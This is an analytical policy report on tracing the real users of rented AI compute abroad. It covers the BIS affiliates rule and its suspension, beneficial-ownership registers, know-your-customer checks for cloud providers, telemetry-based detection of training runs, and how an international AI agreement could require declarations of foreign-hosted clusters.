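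BIS adds owners' stakes together. In its example, listed companies A and B own 35% and 15% of Company C, which makes C restricted. C owns half of Company D, so D is restricted too, even though A and B's combined indirect stake in it is only 25%. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest applies. BIS borrowed this long-standing method from OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions.

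A small change in one link can remove the automatic restriction. If the Cayman company held 49% of the Singaporean company rather than 50%, the restriction would no longer apply, even though the parent's multiplied stake would fall only from 30% to 29.4%. BIS anticipated this and told exporters to treat a significant minority stake, or shared board members, as a warning sign that calls for more checks. It also invited comments on whether to lower the threshold.

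An exporter that knew a listed firm owned part of its customer had to find out how much. If it couldn't, it had to resolve the doubt, apply for a license or find an exception. Liability was strict, so an exporter could break the rule without knowing who the owner was, although its knowledge would affect the penalty.

Kharon, a company that sells ownership-screening data, estimated that such a rule would cover thousands of additional subsidiaries. Most were in Russia and China, but hundreds were in trade and finance hubs, including Singapore. Kharon has a commercial interest in the problem, but its estimate is plausible for a list with more than 3,400 entries. BIS expected only about 245 more license applications a year. Many of the subsidiaries may never buy controlled American goods, and some exporters would presumably drop a doubtful customer rather than apply.

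The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, after which it was to return automatically. A few days before the suspension was due to end, BIS filed the *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), which extends it through 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the delay to the truce between the US and China. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that Beijing also suspended its own restrictions for another two months from 10 November. Unless BIS extends the suspension again, the affiliates rule will return in January, about five weeks before the deadline for existing data centers under the remote access rule.

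In the meantime the old approach applies, but being unlisted doesn't always protect a company. Kharon's *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ* quotes BIS guidance that an unlisted company probably breaks the rules if it acts as "an agent, a front, or a shell company" for a listed one. An investigator would have to show that the company was acting in one of these roles, whereas under the affiliates rule a 50% stake would be enough.

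BIS named seven companies individually in November 2026, and while the affiliates rule is suspended, a new Megaspeed subsidiary would not automatically be covered. The rule would extend restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed company. It would do much less about Alibaba, because it passes restrictions down from owners to the companies they own. A listing for Apex does not restrict Apex's parent or another shell that the parent sets up. The 2025 rule only advised caution with the parents of listed companies.

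### Researchers who asked for anonymous companies

Ownership registers depend partly on the firms that set up companies for clients, since these firms often collect the first identity documents. Political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested such firms in the early 2010s and described the results in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in some 180 countries, posing as consultants who wanted to form a company and keep their identities confidential.

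The researchers randomly varied the emails to compare responses to different kinds of client. Some supposed clients came from small, rich countries with little corruption. Others worked in government procurement in a country with a reputation for corruption, or had a background that might suggest terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the international rules on identification, and some offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

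Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, such as a certified copy of a passport, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens and developing countries followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules made little difference, but offering them extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents.

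These results suggest that the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands may not be where identity checks are weakest in a chain of companies. A service provider there may well have a copy of the owner's passport when a provider in Delaware does not, but an outsider would have difficulty getting access to it.

A client who wants anonymity can also keep asking more firms. If each firm that replies has a 22% chance of requiring no documents, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such offer is 1 − 0.78⁵, or about 71%, among five replies and about 92% among ten. A country where most firms obey the rules can therefore still supply anonymous companies to a persistent client, unless the authorities find and close the careless firms.

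For a later study, *Banking Bad?*, the same researchers formed real companies and asked banks around the world to open accounts for them. Signs that a client was riskier had surprisingly little effect on how the banks responded. This matters for clusters because a shell company that rents thousands of chips needs a bank account to pay for them, and governments rely heavily on banks to notice suspicious clients.

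The shell-company experiment ended before the researchers bought any companies, so some firms might have asked for documents later. Many firms never replied, and their silence may have been a refusal. The emails also predate most of today's registers and Singapore's 2025 licensing rules for firms that set up companies, so the 22% figure may be too high for 2026. On the other hand, the test was an easy one for the firms. A well-funded tenant would be more likely to send a local lawyer or a willing nominee with valid papers.

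### Control that leaves no shareholding

Nominees are the most obvious problem. Tan Yong Pong was Megaspeed's registered owner, and outsiders still don't know whether he acted for himself. The Beijing developer's company in Kuala Lumpur had three Malaysian directors. If a nominee signs a private agreement to hold shares for someone else, the register will show the nominee as the owner until one of them reports the agreement.

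A lender can also have power over a company without owning it. Loan agreements often limit what a borrower may spend or sell, and they may let the lender take over shares in the borrower after a missed payment. Customers who prepay can gain similar power. A company with as little cash of its own as Megaspeed would find it hard to refuse requests from a customer that had advanced it billions.

An exclusive contract can even give a company control of a business it doesn't own. Alibaba and many other Chinese technology companies that sell shares abroad have long used contracts rather than shareholdings to control certain businesses inside China, because Chinese law limits foreign ownership in those sectors. They still include these businesses in their accounts, since the accounting rules are based on who has power over a business and takes its gains and losses. A cloud operator built around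 one tenant could be controlled in much the same way. Someone would have to read its contract with the tenant to find out who can choose the hardware, approve other customers or buy the chips at the end of the lease.

Often the user of a cluster has no hidden control over its owner. Indosat's owners have no connection to INF, so even a perfect ownership register would not show who uses the Jakarta cluster. The same is true of most capacity that large American cloud companies rent out.

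Registers can reveal more when combined with other records. If a landlord's tenant list includes a new company with a million dollars in capital and a contract for 10,000 accelerators, the mismatch is a good reason to ask who is paying. An address at an accounting firm is weaker evidence, because thousands of unrelated companies may use the same corporate secretary. For that reason, the BIS affiliates rule did not automatically restrict the subsidiaries of unlisted companies that merely share a listed address.

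### A register of large compute contracts

A government could ask about compute directly instead of trying to infer the user from share ownership. Operators would report each customer with access to more than a set amount, and the customer would sign a statement saying whether it was using the machines itself or for someone else. A useful entry would include:

- the tenant, its ultimate parent and the end user, if different
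- the site and the number and type of accelerators
- the dates of the contract and any transfer to another tenant
- who paid for the hardware, including loans and prepayments from tenants
- any right of the tenant to buy the chips or exclude other customers

Disclosing tenants would have identified INF and Tencent, which ownership registers miss, and given officials Apex's name. The ownership register would then have helped them trace Apex to Alibaba. Adding tenants to Malaysia's planned data center disclosures would be a fairly small change to the rules, though operators would probably resist it.

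The number of filings could be manageable. BIS's threshold of 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s. If companies around the world could rent about 9 million H100-equivalents, as King estimated, there could be no more than about 12,000 contracts of that size at once. Even if the rentable total had doubled since then, there would be far fewer contracts than the 32 million companies that the Corporate Transparency Act was meant to cover. The register would need a rule for adding smaller contracts together, or a tenant could stay off it by renting through several companies.

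A tenant can lie on a disclosure form. But a signed statement about the end user gives prosecutors something specific to disprove, as Singapore's server-fraud case shows. Officials could also check the entries against records of imports, power use and payments.

### Privacy and cost

Public ownership registers can expose people to fraud, harassment or even kidnapping, and many owners have done nothing to justify publishing their details. This would be less of a concern for a compute register, because most entries could name companies and leave out home addresses and family shareholdings. The more serious objection is that competitors could learn from a tenant's contracts when the tenant was preparing a large training run and how much it could spend.

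Confidential filing would meet most of that objection, but it would stop outsiders from checking the records. Transparency International EU describes how its Czech branch used Slovakia's public register in 2018 to identify the Czech prime minister as the beneficiary of a major agricultural company. If only officials had had access, they might never have looked, or might have preferred not to. A compromise would be to publish each site's operator and total number of chips, and let only officials and approved investigators see who the tenants are. Reporters could still notice if far more chips had been imported for a site than its operator reported.

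The direct cost of filing is small. FinCEN estimated in 2022 that a first ownership report would cost about $85 for a simple company and $2,600 for a complicated one. Even at ten times the higher figure, 12,000 reports on compute contracts would cost about $310 million, or $26,000 each, while the hardware for a single contract at the threshold costs at least $13 million. Governments would also have to pay people to check the reports, because an unchecked register would mainly burden honest companies.

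Some business would move to places without an ownership disclosure rule. This may have happened in Luxembourg. In 2020, the year after it opened its public ownership register, more companies deregistered than registered there for the first time in the country's history. Transparency International EU sees this as a sign of how much secrecy there had been. The pandemic or a clear-out of dormant companies could also have contributed, but some owners probably preferred to leave. A large cluster is harder to move than a shell company because it needs a building, cooling and tens of megawatts of power, but its tenants can leave more easily.

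## Would customer checks by cloud providers find the real user?

A careful check would identify a tenant like INF Tech, which signed with Indosat in its own name, and could often trace a simple shell company to its parent. It would fail if the operator helped hide the tenant. In several known cases, the operator knew the real user but had no duty to record the name and report it.

Banks have long had to make such checks, under the name "know your customer". Applied to AI compute, they would cover who the customer is, who owns it, who pays, what the machines are for and whether anyone else will use them. Apex, very probably the Singaporean shell through which Alibaba rented Megaspeed's chips, shows how each part might work:

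1. The operator confirms that the company exists and that the person signing may act for it. Apex would have passed, since it is a real company.
2. The operator asks who owns the company. A reporter can't force Apex to produce the papers that lead to Alibaba, but an operator can refuse to rent to it without them.
3. The operator looks at where the money comes from. A payment from another Alibaba company would have revealed the connection even if the ownership papers did not.
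4. The tenant states what it plans to run, on how many chips and for how long. A company with no products of its own should be able to explain why it needs thousands of accelerators.
5. The tenant states whether it will resell the compute or let another company use it, and names that company.
6. The operator repeats the check when the tenant's use passes a set level or its owner changes. Otherwise a tenant could pass as a small customer with eight chips and later rent thousands.

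Whether customer checks find the real user depends on how thoroughly the cloud provider does them. The experiments with anonymous companies found that many firms that set up companies for clients skip even the first step of such checks.

### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

In 2023, American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government impose one, as Microsoft had also suggested. Their scheme would apply only to customers who used a great deal of compute. Providers would keep records on these customers, look for signs of fraud and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile supplied by the government. The Commerce Department would run the scheme, and new export rules could limit how much compute companies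 on the Entity List could rent.

Egan and Heim wanted to set the threshold by the total number of operations a customer performs, which a provider can work out from its bills. Unlike the November 2026 rule's limit on chips, this would eventually catch a customer that rents a modest cluster for years. But the provider knows the number of chips on the first day, while the total number of operations may pass the limit only after the customer has finished training a model.

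Egan and Heim cite work from earlier in 2023 in which researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) set out options for controlling access to compute through the cloud. Heim and other colleagues took the idea further in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), proposing that cloud companies keep records for AI regulators, verify what customers tell them and in some cases enforce the rules by cutting a customer off.

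The US government came closest to a general requirement in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and the customers' beneficial owners, and record details such as addresses and means of payment. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

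The department had not issued a final rule when the Biden administration left office a year later. The part about AI training relied on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks relied on an order that Trump had signed in January 2021, so a later administration could revive them more easily. Even if it had taken effect, the proposal would have missed most of the clusters in Southeast Asia. Indosat, for example, is not an American cloud company, so it would have had to check INF's identity only if it was reselling an American company's service.

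### The validated end-user program

BIS introduced its most demanding customer checks in October 2024, for foreign data center companies that wanted to receive advanced chips without applying for a license each time. Companies could choose whether to apply for this status, called data center validated end user. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) lists what an applicant had to disclose, including:

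- its current and potential customers, unless the law or other exceptional circumstances prevented this
- any business with organizations on US restricted lists
- the security of each site and how it controlled tenants' access to the machines
- how much compute its various uses required

The host country's government also had to give the US government assurances about how the technology would be used. Once approved, the company had to accept on-site reviews by US officials. Every six months it had to report which chips it had, when they arrived, how it was using them and who its customers were.

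Reports like these could have cleared up much of the Megaspeed case. US officials could have compared the company's inventory with its imports every six months, and the customer list would probably have included Apex. But Megaspeed had little reason to apply. The program, which had the strictest checks, covered only countries where chip exports already needed a license. In 2024 these did not include Malaysia or Singapore, where Chinese firms rented the most compute.

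The AI Diffusion Rule revised the program in January 2025 and gave approved companies a year to meet new security standards, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The think tank CSIS expected the revised version to show the US government much more about who was renting compute. Its *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* identified one remaining gap, which was that third-party companies could still obtain smaller amounts and pass them on. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Approval of this kind would be worth more to a Malaysian operator today than in 2024, because chip exports to Malaysia now need a license.

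### The two rules of 2026

Under the January 2026 rule on sales of chips like the H200 to China, an exporter that wants BIS to consider its application case by case must describe how the buyer will screen remote users of the chips. It must also list any intended cloud customers located in China or seven other countries, or with their headquarters or ultimate parent there. A buyer that rents out the chips must agree not to pass the weights (parameters) of models trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS allows it.

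These conditions apply to data centers inside China, where the main worry is that a commercial buyer will rent chips to the Chinese military. BIS says it will routinely confirm parts of what exporters certify, but its inspectors need Beijing's cooperation to visit a Chinese data center. The condition on weights would be especially hard to check, because a tenant can copy a trained model's weights like any other file.

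Data centers elsewhere come under the November 2026 rule and its customer checks. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the license requirement covers direct and indirect access, so an operator can't ignore a Chinese company that rents through somebody else. But BIS's summary doesn't list the documents an operator must collect or require regular customer lists like those in the 2024 program. An operator that finds no Chinese customers may have nothing to report, so BIS would not learn how thoroughly the operator had checked.

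### Nvidia's quota

Nvidia's reported 49% cap on its cloud partners' Chinese business is a much looser check. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) cites five people who told the Financial Times about the cap. Nvidia's sales staff passed on the requirement verbally, and it applied only to new contracts. Nvidia would neither confirm nor deny it. Without a written rule, outsiders can't tell what partners had to prove or whether Nvidia checked who was behind the names on their customer lists.

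They also can't tell what the partners had to count. Different reports describe the limit as a share of services, revenue or chips. Suppose an operator rents 6,000 chips to Chinese customers at $2 an hour under long contracts, and 4,000 to others at $3.50. The Chinese customers use 60% of the chips but bring in only 46% of the revenue, so the operator would meet a limit based on revenue but exceed one based on chips.

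Later that month, companies that sell Nvidia chips reportedly went further and refused to supply cloud companies that planned to rent any of the new capacity to Chinese firms. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, attributes this to a CNBC report based on two people familiar with the matter. Thousands of B300s, a newer Blackwell chip, have gone up for sale since the November rule took effect, many of them meant for data centers with Chinese customers. Each sale brings in a new owner who has to check tenants from scratch. Rental prices for B300s have also fallen by about 7% in a month, which may make some owners less choosy about their tenants.

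### What an operator can see without reading customer data

An operator has to count chips and hours to bill a tenant, and those counts are enough to estimate the largest model the tenant could have trained. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 H100s for 29 days. A tenant that has used 100,000 chip-hours can't have done a run that size on those machines, even at full speed.

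The operator can usually also measure electricity use and how much data passes through its network, without reading the data. The table shows typical patterns.

| What the operator sees | Large training run | Answering users' requests | What can blur the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accelerators | Often thousands, linked as one system | Many small groups that work separately | A popular service can need as many chips in total |
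| Duration | Weeks or months, then a stop | As long as the service runs | A developer may start its next run immediately |
| Data between servers | Heavy and regular, across the whole cluster | Mostly within each group | Some scientific computing is similar |
| Data to and from outside | A large delivery at the start and little afterwards | Constant small messages | A tenant may bring its data on hard drives |
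| Load | Steady for days, with short regular dips | Rises and falls with users' waking hours | Large jobs without waiting users can also run steadily |

The patterns have become less distinct as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Producing those answers is part of training, but it is much the same work as serving users.

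Usage data also can't identify the tenant, because a training run by Alibaba would look much like one of the same size by a Singaporean start-up. It is more useful for testing what the tenant said when it signed up. If a small trading company keeps 10,000 accelerators busy for three months, the operator should ask again whose model is being trained. The data would help less in checking whether a Chinese customer qualifies for the November rule's exemption for recommender systems, since those need training too.

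### Telling training from other work

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to recognize AI training automatically from nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power draw, temperature and memory use. The readings don't reveal a customer's code, data or model. Their software learned to distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, using 1,404 recordings from nine types of chip.

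The software may still produce many false alarms. It caught 98.9% of training but also mislabeled about 3% of other work as training. Suppose 1,000 tenants say they only run finished models, and ten of them are secretly training. The software would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about 30 honest tenants, so about three out of four alarms would be wrong. An operator could talk to 40 customers, but it should not disconnect anyone because of a single alarm.

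Rahman and Tajdari also tested 20 kinds of disguise, improving their software over five rounds as they invented new ones. It detected at least 90% of the training under 15 of them. On the hardest cases that were new to the software, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. The largest tests used eight chips, so the results may not carry over to clusters of thousands. However, the software detected at least 99.6% of training that used several chips at once, which gives some reason for optimism.

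An operator could falsify the readings it gives an outsider. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used an external probe to measure the current flowing to a single H200. The method distinguished training, use of finished models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to the classification software. An inspector could use such a probe without trusting the operator's software, but would still have to enter the building to attach it.

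*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found more serious limits. It tested three detection rules on power patterns whose source was known. Five kinds of non-training work had a power rhythm similar to that of training, and every rule mistook them for training at least 97% of the time. Two of the rules recognized one kind of real training, in which the chips did not all work in step, only 59% and 47% of the time. Power use can therefore give an operator a reason to ask questions, but it can't prove or rule out that a tenant is training a model.

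A monitor could also look for signs of training by watching for changes in the chip's memory, because training keeps changing a model's weights and ordinary use does not. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that this method would take up to three years to develop. It considered the precision of the arithmetic an unreliable clue, because developers have also trained large models at low precision.

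### Resellers and customers with several providers

An operator can check a reseller thoroughly and still learn nothing about the reseller's customers. Chinese universities, for example, have sought AWS accounts through intermediaries. The January 2024 proposal would have made foreign resellers check their own customers, but these firms are often small and have a strong interest in making the sale. An operator could instead require a reseller to name every customer above a certain size, and then confirm the largest ones itself. Resellers would dislike this because the operator could then take their customers, so it might be better for an independent auditor to hold the names.

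In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues compare renting from several providers to dividing bank deposits to avoid attention. A provider can fairly easily add up a customer's use across its own data centers, but adding it up across providers would require them to share commercially sensitive information, which could raise competition law problems. Heim and colleagues suggest a technical system for sharing it securely. They also think a customer would struggle to find more than ten providers with enough compute, let alone use them all unnoticed.

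This argument is more convincing for the largest models. For a 90-day run of 10^26 operations, a customer would have to go unnoticed at 43 or more data centers, each at the November rule's limit of about 760 H100s, but a run of 10^25 would need only five. Customers also have more specialist AI cloud companies to choose from than in 2024. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) is more pessimistic than Heim and colleagues, and concludes that those hiding widely spread training currently seem to have the advantage over those trying to detect it.

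Sharing customers' names would help little if a customer used a different shell company with each provider. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends assuming that a cloud company's many customers might all be working for one actor. Providers would have to compare beneficial owners and bank accounts as well as names. They could send this information to a government office instead of to each other, which should reduce the competition problem and would let officials add up the totals.

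### Complicit operators and landlords

The Malaysian data center operator that asked a Chinese developer to rent through a local company had all the information a customer form would ask for, but wanted to hide it from others. A check that relies on the operator's own records can't detect this kind of concealment, so an outside inspector would have to compare the records with bank payments, interview staff or measure the machines directly. Rahman and Tajdari assume that an operator could tamper with the readings their method uses unless the chips had special protection, so the method is easier to use against a dishonest tenant than a dishonest operator.

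Operators that knowingly help hide the real user are probably less common than operators that would rather not know who their largest customer is. The 2024 program's on-site reviews would have given the reluctant operators a reason to ask, since US officials could have requested to see the customer's answers.

Some landlords, such as DayOne in the Megaspeed case, rent out only space, power and cooling. Such a landlord can't count chip-hours, and because it sells no computing, the January 2024 proposal would not have covered it. It does know the tenant's name and electricity use. If the tenant rents out its machines, as Speedmatrix did, the tenant should be the one checking customers.

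If the tenant uses the machines itself, there is no cloud provider to carry out the check. Egan and Heim foresaw this and suggested that the scheme might eventually cover large companies that use their own chips.

### Privacy, cost and competition

Customers may not want a provider or a government to know what they are doing. Egan and Heim reply that providers already collect usage figures for billing. If a regulator needs to know more, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes technology that could let a customer prove particular facts about its work without revealing its code or data. For instance, a customer might prove that a training run stayed below a certain size.

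These replies only partly solve the problem. A cloud company can infer from a sudden increase in chip-hours that a customer is training a new model, and some cloud companies, such as Google, develop competing models. Physical measurements can also reveal more than intended. Rahman and Tajdari cite earlier research that used the magnetic field around a chip's power cable to work out the structure of the neural network running on the chip. Rules on customer checks should therefore limit who can see the measurements, how detailed they are and how long anyone may keep them.

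Customer checks would add little to the cost of large rentals. At $2 per chip-hour, 760 H100s cost about $13 million a year, so even a $100,000 investigation of the tenant would add less than 1%. For a university that rents eight chips, the same investigation could cost almost as much as a year's rent. Checking only rentals above a size threshold would avoid most of this burden. In SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association objected that the AI Diffusion Rule covered a vast range of ordinary products regardless of how buyers used them or how large their clusters were. That objection was to licensing, but it would also be a fair criticism of customer checks without a threshold.

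A stricter provider can also lose customers to a more relaxed one. Udinmwen reports that one foreign cloud provider said Nvidia's quota "will definitely hurt business". If only American cloud companies had to check their customers, hidden tenants could rent elsewhere, and honest ones might follow to avoid the paperwork. The November rule reduces this problem because it applies to advanced American chips wherever they are. But a large cloud company can afford a team of investigators more easily than a small Malaysian one can. Egan and Heim wanted other countries to adopt the same standards for similar reasons.

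Checks could also lead operators to turn away anyone who seems Chinese, including customers they could legally serve. Banks have sometimes dropped whole groups of customers because refusing them was cheaper than investigating them. The reported refusal to supply cloud companies that have any Chinese customers is similarly broad, since the November rule would let BIS license a large rental and doesn't require a license for a small one. Blanket refusals would give Chinese firms more reason to set up shell companies, because they couldn't rent under their own names even when the law allows it.

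## How could an AI agreement cover compute outside a party's territory?

An agreement could cover foreign-hosted compute by requiring each state to declare the large clusters on its own territory and those that it or its companies own, pay for or use elsewhere. China and Malaysia would then both declare a cluster that a Chinese firm rents in Malaysia, and a verifier could compare the two declarations. No AI agreement requires this yet. The closest model is a 1997 nuclear protocol, but an agreement that copied its wording would miss many private companies that rent compute abroad.

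US export law mostly puts pressure on Chinese firms through their suppliers and hosts. A treaty could also bind the Chinese government, which can order Alibaba or ByteDance to report where they run their models.

### Territory or control

A duty to declare all compute on a state's territory is fairly easy to enforce, because the state can send its own officials into the buildings. However, it can miss foreign tenants. Under such a duty, Indonesia would have declared the Jakarta cluster, probably under Indosat's name, and China would not have had to mention the tenant, INF Tech.

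Under a duty based on control, China would also have to declare INF's use. If control meant only ownership, the duty would not cover INF and Tencent, which only rent. Adding clusters that a company has funded might cover the prepayments reported in the Megaspeed case, but would still leave out ordinary rentals, so the duty has to mention use explicitly. Baker and colleagues propose that organizations separately declare the large amounts of compute they own and the large amounts they use. They also count chips at many locations as one cluster if a single organization controls them. A company with 2,000 chips in each of five countries would therefore have to declare 10,000.

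A state that wants to hide a training run in Johor can omit it whether it has to declare the compute on its territory or the compute it controls, but a control-based duty makes the omission easier to punish. The missing entry is then itself a breach, and a lease or a bank record may be enough to prove it. If the duty is purely territorial, omitting the run doesn't make the declaration false, and the state's partners have to show that it trained something forbidden.

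One drawback is that the same chips would be declared more than once. Malaysia would declare Megaspeed's machines there because it hosts them, Singapore because the company that owned them is based there, and China because Alibaba is based there. A verifier would need serial numbers or a common site code to avoid counting the same chips three times.

Richardson and colleagues suggest that governments reach data centers abroad through their operators, which would keep records and enforce rules. This would work well for a data center in Malaysia run by an American cloud company. It would work less well in the Jakarta case, where the operator was Indonesian and only the tenant was Chinese.

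### The nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. After its inspectors missed a secret Iraqi program before the 1991 Gulf War, its board approved the Additional Protocol, a standard text for stronger agreements with individual states.

Article 2.a(i) of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) requires a state to declare certain nuclear research "carried out anywhere", including in other countries, and to describe the work and give its location. The requirement covers research that is connected with the nuclear fuel cycle, involves no nuclear material, and is funded, specifically authorized or controlled by the state or carried out on its behalf.

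The rule for private research is weaker. A state must make "every reasonable effort" to report such work on its own territory, and only if it concerns enrichment, reprocessing or some kinds of nuclear waste. It doesn't have to report what its private companies do abroad on their own account, though the host state may have to make an effort to do so. An AI treaty with the same wording would let China omit the chips Alibaba rents abroad unless the Chinese government had funded, authorized or controlled the work. To close this gap, the treaty could cover every company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the declaring state, the same test the November 2026 rule applies to customers.

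Inspectors could also easily be unable to enter research sites abroad. A state must let them into the research locations it has declared, but if it can't, it need only make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. China, for example, can't open a building in Indonesia to inspectors unless Indonesia separately agrees.

The protocol also shows how such a duty can shrink or age:

- **Exemptions for powerful states.** Under the version published by the UK Government (2024), Britain declares research anywhere only if it is relevant to a state without nuclear weapons. A similar exemption for the leading AI powers would remove the most important users.
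- **Outdated lists.** The IAEA's board can amend the protocol's equipment lists, and changes take effect after four months. According to VCDNP's *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022), nobody had used this power in 25 years. A treaty that listed chips by model name would be out of date much sooner, so a measure of performance such as TPP would work better.

### Comparing two declarations

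The protocol already uses a form of double reporting for trade in listed equipment. Every quarter, the exporting state reports the quantity and intended place of use of each shipment. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm the details within 60 days.

An AI verifier could do the same with the host and user states. Suppose two states have joined an agreement and companies from one rent clusters in the other. The table shows every large cluster in the host country that either state has declared.

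| Site | Host state's entry | User state's entry | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 chips, rented to a company from the user state | 10,000 chips | The entries agree |
| B | 4,000 chips, rented to a local company | None | The tenant really is local, or it is a shell company |
| C | 6,000 chips, rented to a company from the user state | 8,000 chips | Somebody miscounted, or 2,000 chips are elsewhere |
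| D | None | 3,000 chips | The host missed a cluster, or the user gave the wrong address |

The host has declared 20,000 chips and the user 21,000. A verifier who compared only these totals might dismiss the difference as a counting error, although the two states agree about just one site in four.

Now suppose that exporters reported sending 28,000 chips to the host country. The four sites account for 23,000 to 25,000, depending on who is right about site C. The remaining 3,000 to 5,000 chips appear in neither declaration. They could be in a warehouse, in another country, or running in a hidden cluster. If the chips are H100s, 5,000 of them could perform 10^24 operations, the training limit in one draft treaty, in under three days.

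Site B is the hardest to judge because an honest local tenant would produce the same entries as a shell company. Most such tenants would presumably be honest, so the verifier would have to use their ownership, payments and size to decide which ones to investigate.

When the IAEA finds an inconsistency, it normally has to let the state explain before it asks for access. It can skip this step if a delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. A verifier of an AI agreement would probably need this exception more often, because a tenant can delete its files in minutes. The agreement could also require operators to keep usage records for a set period, so that some evidence would remain after a quick deletion.

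Timing can also create false matches. Under the draft treaty with the 10^24 limit, states would update their chip registers every 90 days, but 1,000 H100s could reach the limit in about 12 days. A tenant could arrive after one update, train a forbidden model and leave before the next. The declarations should therefore list every tenant since the last update, not just those present on the reporting day. They should also use the same units and dates. Seven years after the protocol, the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) gave states a common format for their nuclear declarations.

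Matching declarations from the host and the user are good evidence only if the two have different interests. Two allies could agree to leave out the same cluster, so the exporter's figures are useful as a third record.

### What AI treaty proposals say

Much of the research on verifying AI agreements begins with finding the chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a directory of chip owners, so that inspectors could choose chips at random and check what their owners had used them for. Baker and colleagues consider a register of individual chips helpful but not strictly necessary. Neither record would include anyone who rents chips from their owners.

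*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets three goals: locating compute, confirming that known compute is not performing a large training run, and confirming that the results of tests on a model are genuine. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) similarly separates unauthorized data centers from unauthorized training runs. A foreign-hosted cluster could be an authorized data center where an unknown tenant carries out an unauthorized run.

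A newer catalog, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), groups 28 methods by what they target. One group is for finding covert projects and another for checking how declared chips are used. Secret training on a rented cluster falls under both. If different teams handled the two groups, the first might ignore the cluster because it was declared, and the second might accept the tenant's name without checking who controlled the tenant.

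The most detailed treaty text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. Its chip register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of chips, and serial numbers where available. Tenants are not among the required details. Other articles deal with foreign use better:

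- **Training.** A state may not carry out a training run above 10^24 operations, or let anyone in its jurisdiction do so. The ban on the state's own training has no territorial limit.
- **Research.** A state may not help with prohibited research by hosting it or providing chips. The commentary gives the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country remotely operates chips in a third. All three states would be responsible for stopping their part.
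- **Transfers.** A state must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and both sender and receiver must coordinate international transfers with the treaty's technical body. This would help with diversion, but a new tenant can start using a cluster without moving a chip.

The inspection rules in MIRI's draft treaty could make it hard to inspect sites in a third country. The host must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but the treaty's executive council must first approve the inspection by consensus. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so China could block an inspection of a Malaysian data center that a Chinese company was suspected of using, even if Malaysia wanted it. The draft also allows at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country, a limit that a country with as many data centers as Malaysia could quickly reach.

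The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI based these inspections, has a broader clause that lets a member request an inspection on another member's territory or in "any other place under the jurisdiction or control" of that member. An AI treaty could adopt this wording and let the host approve an inspection without the user's consent.

Baker and colleagues also consider who is to blame when a forbidden run is found on a rented cluster. They suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, because they should notice them before an international verifier does. A failure to report could then be evidence that the provider or host was complicit. That inference seems reasonable for an operator that had just helped its tenant change names, but it would be unfair to a host government that had asked the right questions and received convincing false documents. The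 US threat to penalize countries that tolerate evasion raises the same difficulty.

### Hosts and users outside the agreement

Some states will not join an AI agreement. The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and 141 states had one in force by March 2023, according to the IAEA. The table shows how much a verifier could rely on declarations if only some hosts and users joined.

| | User's state has joined | User's state has not joined |
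|---|---|---|
| **Host has joined** | Two declarations to compare | The host declares the cluster and can admit inspectors |
| **Host has not joined** | The user's state declares it, but inspectors need the host's consent | No declarations |

A host outside the agreement is especially attractive to a member state that wants to cheat. The state can leave the cluster out of its declaration, and there will be no host declaration to check it against. Baker and colleagues therefore want commitments from every state that hosts large amounts of compute. They suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative countries. MIRI's draft would normally bar chip sales to states outside the agreement. This would give those states a reason to join but would not remove the chips they already had.

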